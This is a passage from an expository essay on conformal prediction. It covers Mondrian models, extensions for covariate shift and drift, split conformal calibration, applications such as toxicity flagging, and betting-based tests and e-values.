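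Shafer and Vovk's remedy is the *exchangeability-within-label* model, one of what they call Mondrian models. The p-value of a candidate label is the fraction of examples with that label, including the new one, that score at least as high as the new one, so a possible 5 is compared only with other 5s. This brought the error rate for 5s close to 5%, but many more regions contained several digits. The predictor also needs 19 examples of a label, not just 19 in all, before it can exclude that label at 95% confidence.

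The model also requires a weaker assumption. Images of the same digit must be exchangeable with one another, but the digits themselves can follow any pattern, so the guarantee still holds if 5s become more common. The impossibility result for individual patients doesn't apply here because the guarantee covers only a few categories fixed beforehand, each with many examples.

### When the data are not exchangeable

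Shafer and Vovk call exchangeability an idealisation that real data seldom match exactly. Shafer had put it more strongly in a published comment on Gammerman and Vovk's 2007 exposition, where, as Vovk recalls in the 2025 memoir, he wrote of the IID assumption that "its inadequacy was always obvious". Centuries earlier, Gottfried Leibniz had raised an objection with Jacob Bernoulli, who proved the first law of large numbers, arguing that causes change and probabilities change with them. In a conversation with Vovk and Shafer, the statistician Philip Dawid called the usual picture of a bag of exchangeable items "just so limiting; how boring".

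Vovk, who had similar doubts early on, leaves open in the memoir whether such assumptions are a good starting point. The best evidence that they are comes from methods that start from conformal prediction and replace exchangeability with a weaker assumption. These methods offer quite different guarantees.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to a known change in the distribution of objects, where the relation between object and label stays the same. For example, a hospital might start to see older patients whose illnesses follow the same course as those of earlier patients of the same age. The extended method weights each example by the ratio of its object's probability in the new population to its probability in the old one. The p-value is then the share of the total weight held by examples whose scores are at least as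 high as the new example's. If the weights are correct, the probability of a hit is again at least 1 − ε.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" (2019) reports a test on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, repeated over 5,000 random divisions of the data. Intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 90.2% of the time on ordinary test data. When the researchers resampled the test data to favour certain objects, this fell to 82.2%, and correct weights restored it to 90.8%. The researchers knew the correct weights because they had created the shift themselves. In practice one must estimate the weights from a large set of new objects, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is.

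**A bound for unknown departures.** Often nobody knows how the data are changing. For this case, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use weights fixed in advance, such as weights that shrink by 1% for each step into the past. They prove that the probability of a hit falls below 1 − ε by at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here wᵢ is the weight of the ith old example, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence and its distribution after that example is swapped with the new one. This distance is the largest possible difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. For exchangeable data, every dᵢ is zero, so there is no loss. With all weights equal to 1, the formula also bounds the loss of the ordinary method.

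The bound can be loose. If independent data changed abruptly k steps ago and the weights shrink by 1% a step, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and about 5 after 300. The dᵢ are usually unknown, so the user can't calculate the actual loss.

In practice the weights worked better than these figures suggest. Barber and colleagues ran a test much like the one with the USPS digits, using 3,444 records of electricity transferred between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals were right 89.9% of the time when the records were shuffled but only 85.2% of the time in their original order. Weights raised the 85.2% to 89.0% and made the intervals slightly wider. Another version also gave recent data more influence on the regression itself, which ordinary conformal prediction doesn't allow because its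 score can't depend on the order of the examples. This version was right 89.3% of the time, with narrower intervals than the ordinary ones.

**Adjusting ε along the way.** Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the data at all. Their method changes the working error level after every prediction:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 after an error and 0 after a hit, and γ is a small step size. Errors lower εₜ and so enlarge the next region, while hits slowly shrink it. If εₜ falls below 0, the region contains every label, so an error is impossible and εₜ must rise again. If it goes above 1, the region is empty, which forces an error. Because εₜ can't escape, the surplus or shortage of errors can't keep growing. With a 10% target, a starting level of 10% and their step size of 0.005, the error rate after T predictions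 is always within 181/T of the target. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000.

This guarantee holds for any sequence, even one chosen by an adversary, but it covers only the average. A predictor that repeatedly gave every label nine times and then an empty region once would also be wrong 10% of the time, so the method's behavior over shorter periods matters too. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured the hit rate over windows of 500 trading days. They show four stocks for which a fixed ε clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. For these four, the adaptive method's hit rate stayed within the range that independent errors with a probability of 10% would produce.

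The constant adjustment is a disadvantage when the data are IID, because the regions keep growing and shrinking for no reason. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, determine how much of this disadvantage is unavoidable. They require the error rate after T predictions to be within κ/T^β of the target on every possible sequence, so a larger β is a stricter requirement. They then compare a method with an ideal predictor that knows the distribution, counting a disagreement whenever only one of the two regions contains the true label. Because the method has to learn the distribution, the number of disagreements grows at least as fast as √T. For β up to 1/2, the long-run requirement need not increase this rate. For β above 1/2, the number must grow as fast as T^β.

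Their simulations, with 250,000 predictions in each of 500 runs and a 10% error target, help explain the threshold. Even the ideal predictor's error total would vary by chance around 25,000, with a standard deviation of 150. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the requirement allows a deviation of about 3,000 errors, so the method hardly ever has to override a prediction. With β = 0.7, it allows only about 21, and the method must keep overriding good predictions to stay within the limit.

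The method that achieves the best possible rate uses split conformal prediction, the variant that computes scores on held-out examples, until the next outcome could break the limit. It then gives a region containing every label to prevent an error, or an empty region to force one. In the simulations, it accumulated fewer disagreements than adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps at all three values of β that Gui and colleagues compared. They leave open how to keep the regions informative when the data drift and the long-run requirement still applies.

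## How the tutorial was used and what later work changed

Several of the methods for data whose distribution changes come from statisticians in the United States who took up conformal prediction after 2010, among them Rina Barber, Emmanuel Candès and Ryan Tibshirani. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022), they learned of it not from the tutorial but from Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues, who also introduced it to thousands of other researchers, including Angelopoulos and Bates. *A Gentle Introduction* lists key moments in the method's history, including the day in 2003 when Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor", but omits the tutorial. The tutorial may still have had an indirect effect, since Lei and Wasserman could have read it.

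Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders had already presented conformal prediction at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 1999, nine years before the tutorial. The tutorial added a short, self-contained account in a leading machine learning journal.

### Traces of the tutorial in later work

In *Conformal Prediction*, a review of the theory, Fontana, Zeni and Vantini (2020) name only the 2005 book and a 2014 collection for applied researchers as overviews of the subject. They still relied on the tutorial, and refer readers to it for exchangeability and for the interpretation of prediction regions as hypothesis tests. Their one-sentence summary, that the method determines "precise levels of confidence in new predictions", is the first sentence of the tutorial's abstract with two words added. They also repeat the tutorial's error of defining credibility as the largest ε that makes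 the region empty.

Citation counts also suggest wide use. *Vladimir Vovk*, an undated profile on the website AcademicInfluence.com, gives these totals:

| Work | Citations |
|---|---|
| Tutorial | 625 |
| First conference paper on the method (1998) | 431 |
| Paper introducing split conformal prediction (2002) | 215 |
| *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005) | 194 |
| Gammerman and Vovk's exposition of 2007 (two entries) | 77 and 63 |
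| First proof that successive errors are independent (2002) | 64 |

These figures are rough. The profile lists degrees from Oxford and Stanford for Vovk, who studied in Moscow, and its total for the book is probably much too low, because citation indexes cover books poorly. The comparison with Gammerman and Vovk's exposition is fairer, since both are journal articles about the same method from about the same time. Even with the counts from its two entries added together, that article has less than a quarter of the tutorial's citations, so the tutorial seems to have become the group's standard short reference.

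Citation totals can't show where people learned the method. Someone may have learned it from the book, from Lei and Wasserman's papers or from free software such as the Python library MAPIE, and cited the tutorial afterwards. The low total for the independence proof may mean that few people use the result Shafer and Vovk valued most, or that those who use it cite the tutorial instead.

Specialists still recommend the tutorial. Nguyen, Barber and colleagues write that it "remains popular" in *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, which introduces a journal's special issue, though the preface's six authors include Gammerman and Vovk, so this is not an outside opinion. One blogger, in *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* (2021), started with Angelopoulos and Bates and went back to the tutorial afterwards. The statistician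 Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook *Conformal Prediction* (2022), calls the 2005 book "fundamental, but clunky" and strongly recommends a different tutorial, by Samii, and a paper by Lei and colleagues.

### One calibration set for many predictions

The later introductions also teach a different version of the method. Shafer and Vovk's worked examples all use the full algorithm, which scores each example against all the others, once for every candidate label. With 1,000 old examples and ten possible labels, one prediction can require fitting a model 10,010 times. A variant that leaves the scored example in the training data needs only one fit per label, but those fits must be repeated for each new object. Shortcuts exist for some techniques, such as ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients. Nguyen and colleagues call the full algorithm computationally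 infeasible for deep neural networks.

Split conformal prediction fits the model only once. Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman developed it in 2002, and Angelopoulos and Bates describe it as the most widely used version. It has four steps:

1. Divide the labelled examples into a training set and a calibration set of n examples, and fit the model to the training set alone.
2. Score each calibration example with the fitted model. If the model gives a probability for every label, the score can be 1 minus the probability of the true label.
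3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. For each new object, keep every label that scores no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 examples and the target error rate is 10%. Then (n + 1)(1 − ε) is 900.9, so the cut-off is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the region for a new object contains every label the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

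Setting aside calibration examples saves computation, but the model cannot learn from them, so its predictions are usually somewhat worse and the prediction regions larger. Cross-conformal prediction and a related method called CV+ are compromises that fit a handful of models and use all the data for both training and calibration.

The guarantee for a single prediction follows from the same ranking argument as before. If the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of 1,001 positions. So it is at or below the 901st-lowest calibration score with probability 901/1,001, or 90.01%.

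But this probability is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. In practice the user draws one set and reuses it. If its scores happen to be low, the cut-off is too low for every later prediction, and the errors are no longer independent.

In 2012, Vovk worked out how much the hit rate varies from one calibration set to another. If there are no ties, the hit rate follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)ε rounded down. With n = 1,000 calibration examples and a target error rate ε of 10%, the parameters are 901 and 100, which give a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. The long-run hit rate is between 88.1% and 91.8% for about 95% of calibration sets, and below 90% for about 48%.

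Over 10,000 predictions, the number of errors would be about 1,000, give or take 200 (two standard deviations). If the errors were independent, as they are for the tutorial's smoothed predictor, the margin would be 60. A larger calibration set narrows the gap, because the standard deviation of the hit rate falls from 3 percentage points with 100 calibration examples to 0.3 with 10,000.

Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 examples enough for most purposes. A user who wants more assurance about a particular calibration set can choose a stricter cut-off, the 916th score instead of the 901st, which gives a 95% chance that the long-run error rate will be 10% or less. Statisticians such as Samuel Wilks used the same mathematics in the 1940s, long before conformal prediction, to set "tolerance limits" meant to contain a given share of a population with high probability.

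If the true labels arrive, the user can get the tutorial's guarantee back without refitting the model by adding each new score to the sorted list before making the next prediction. Once the model is fixed, an example's score depends only on that example, so it is a simple nonconformity measure. The calibration examples and the new ones form one growing sequence, to which the proof of independent errors applies. This doesn't help when nobody checks the predictions or when the labels come too late.

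### Applications, including language models

Nguyen and colleagues report that conformal methods underpin anomaly detection in Microsoft's Azure. Citing a paper by Gammerman and two co-authors, they also report that the drug company AstraZeneca has used the methods to reduce the number of compounds it tests in the laboratory. *The Washington Post* used conformal prediction to estimate how many votes for each party remained to be counted in the 2020 US presidential election. John Cherian, one of the *Post* model's two authors, later published on conformal prediction with Gibbs and Candès. The method therefore seems to have reached users through both the Royal Holloway group and the American statisticians.

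Research on conformal methods for large language models has grown quickly, and a review by Ashby and colleagues in the special issue covers 106 papers. Angelopoulos and Bates give an earlier, simpler example, in which a classifier built on the language model BERT detects threats, insults and other toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages in several languages. The classifier gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and the system flags a new comment if its score is above a cut-off calibrated only on non-toxic comments. With a target of wrongly flagging at most 10% of non-toxic comments, the system caught 70% of the toxic ones.

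This is the batch guarantee, with one fixed calibration set. It covers only the non-toxic comments, of which the system should flag at most 10% on average. The 70% of toxic comments caught is a measured result that could be different on another website. The guarantee doesn't limit the share of flagged comments that are harmless. If 50 of every 1,000 comments were toxic, the system would catch 35 of them but could also flag 95 of the other 950, so almost three-quarters of the flagged comments would be harmless.

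Conformal prediction is harder to apply to text that a model generates, because a conformal predictor has to test every possible label and there are too many possible passages to test. Conformal prediction limits the probability that a region misses the true label. An extension called conformal risk control limits the average of some other loss, such as the proportion of relevant items that a system overlooks.

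### Betting after the tutorial

Bill's game in the tutorial runs backward and assumes that the data are exchangeable. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman showed in 2003 that a bettor can also play forward and test that assumption. The bettor starts with $1 and, before each new example, chooses a function f that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. Once the true label is known, the bettor calculates its smoothed p-value, p, and multiplies the capital by f(p). If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform, so the bets are fair and the chance that the capital ever reaches $100 is at most 1%.

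One betting function is f(p) = 1/(2√p), which makes money when p is below 0.25. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the data change so that new examples look unusual compared with the old ones, small p-values become common and the capital grows. Later researchers have used such bets to detect when a data stream has changed. The tests depend on the independence of successive p-values, which the tutorial explains, but they predate the tutorial by five years and do not use its backward game.

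Shafer's "Testing by betting", presented for published discussion in 2021, proposes a method for statistics in general. A researcher would bet against a hypothesis at the odds it implies and report the factor by which the bet multiplied the money, instead of a p-value. The idea comes from game-theoretic probability, the subject of a 2001 book by Shafer and Vovk. Vovk traces that line of work to Kolmogorov's Principle B, the traditional version of Cournot's principle, and the book on conformal prediction to Principle A, which identifies an event's probability with its frequency over many repetitions. The tutorial's betting proof connects the two principles, because Bill's bet relies on Principle B to show how frequent errors will be.

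The factor that Shafer would report is what statisticians now call an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. Leonid Levin introduced e-values, though not under that name, into the theory of randomness that Kolmogorov founded, and Peter Gács simplified them. Vovk used them in the early work on IID and exchangeable sequences. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the first version of conformal prediction used e-values before the group switched to p-values.

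Vovk returned to e-values in 2020, in papers on what is now called conformal e-prediction. In its basic form, the e-value of a candidate label is the new example's score divided by the average score of all n examples:

e = nαₙ / (α₁ + … + αₙ).

If the label is correct, each of the n examples is equally likely to have come last, so its e-value averages exactly 1. The probability that the e-value reaches 1/ε is therefore at most ε, and the predictor excludes any label whose e-value is at least 1/ε. With the group's original 0-or-1 score, the e-value of a support vector is the reciprocal of its p-value, so both methods exclude the same labels.

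With most other scores, e-values exclude fewer labels. For Czuber's counts, the candidate 24 has a p-value of 0.05, just low enough to exclude it at 95% confidence, but its e-value is only 2.6, and exclusion requires 20. No candidate, however large, can reach 20 with this score. Deviations above and below an average always balance, so one number can account for at most half of their total size, which limits the e-value to 10.

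E-values are easier to combine than p-values. The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, even when they depend on one another. A user can therefore split the data into training and calibration sets in several ways, average the resulting e-values for each label, and keep the original guarantee. Doing the same with p-values can double the probability of an error.
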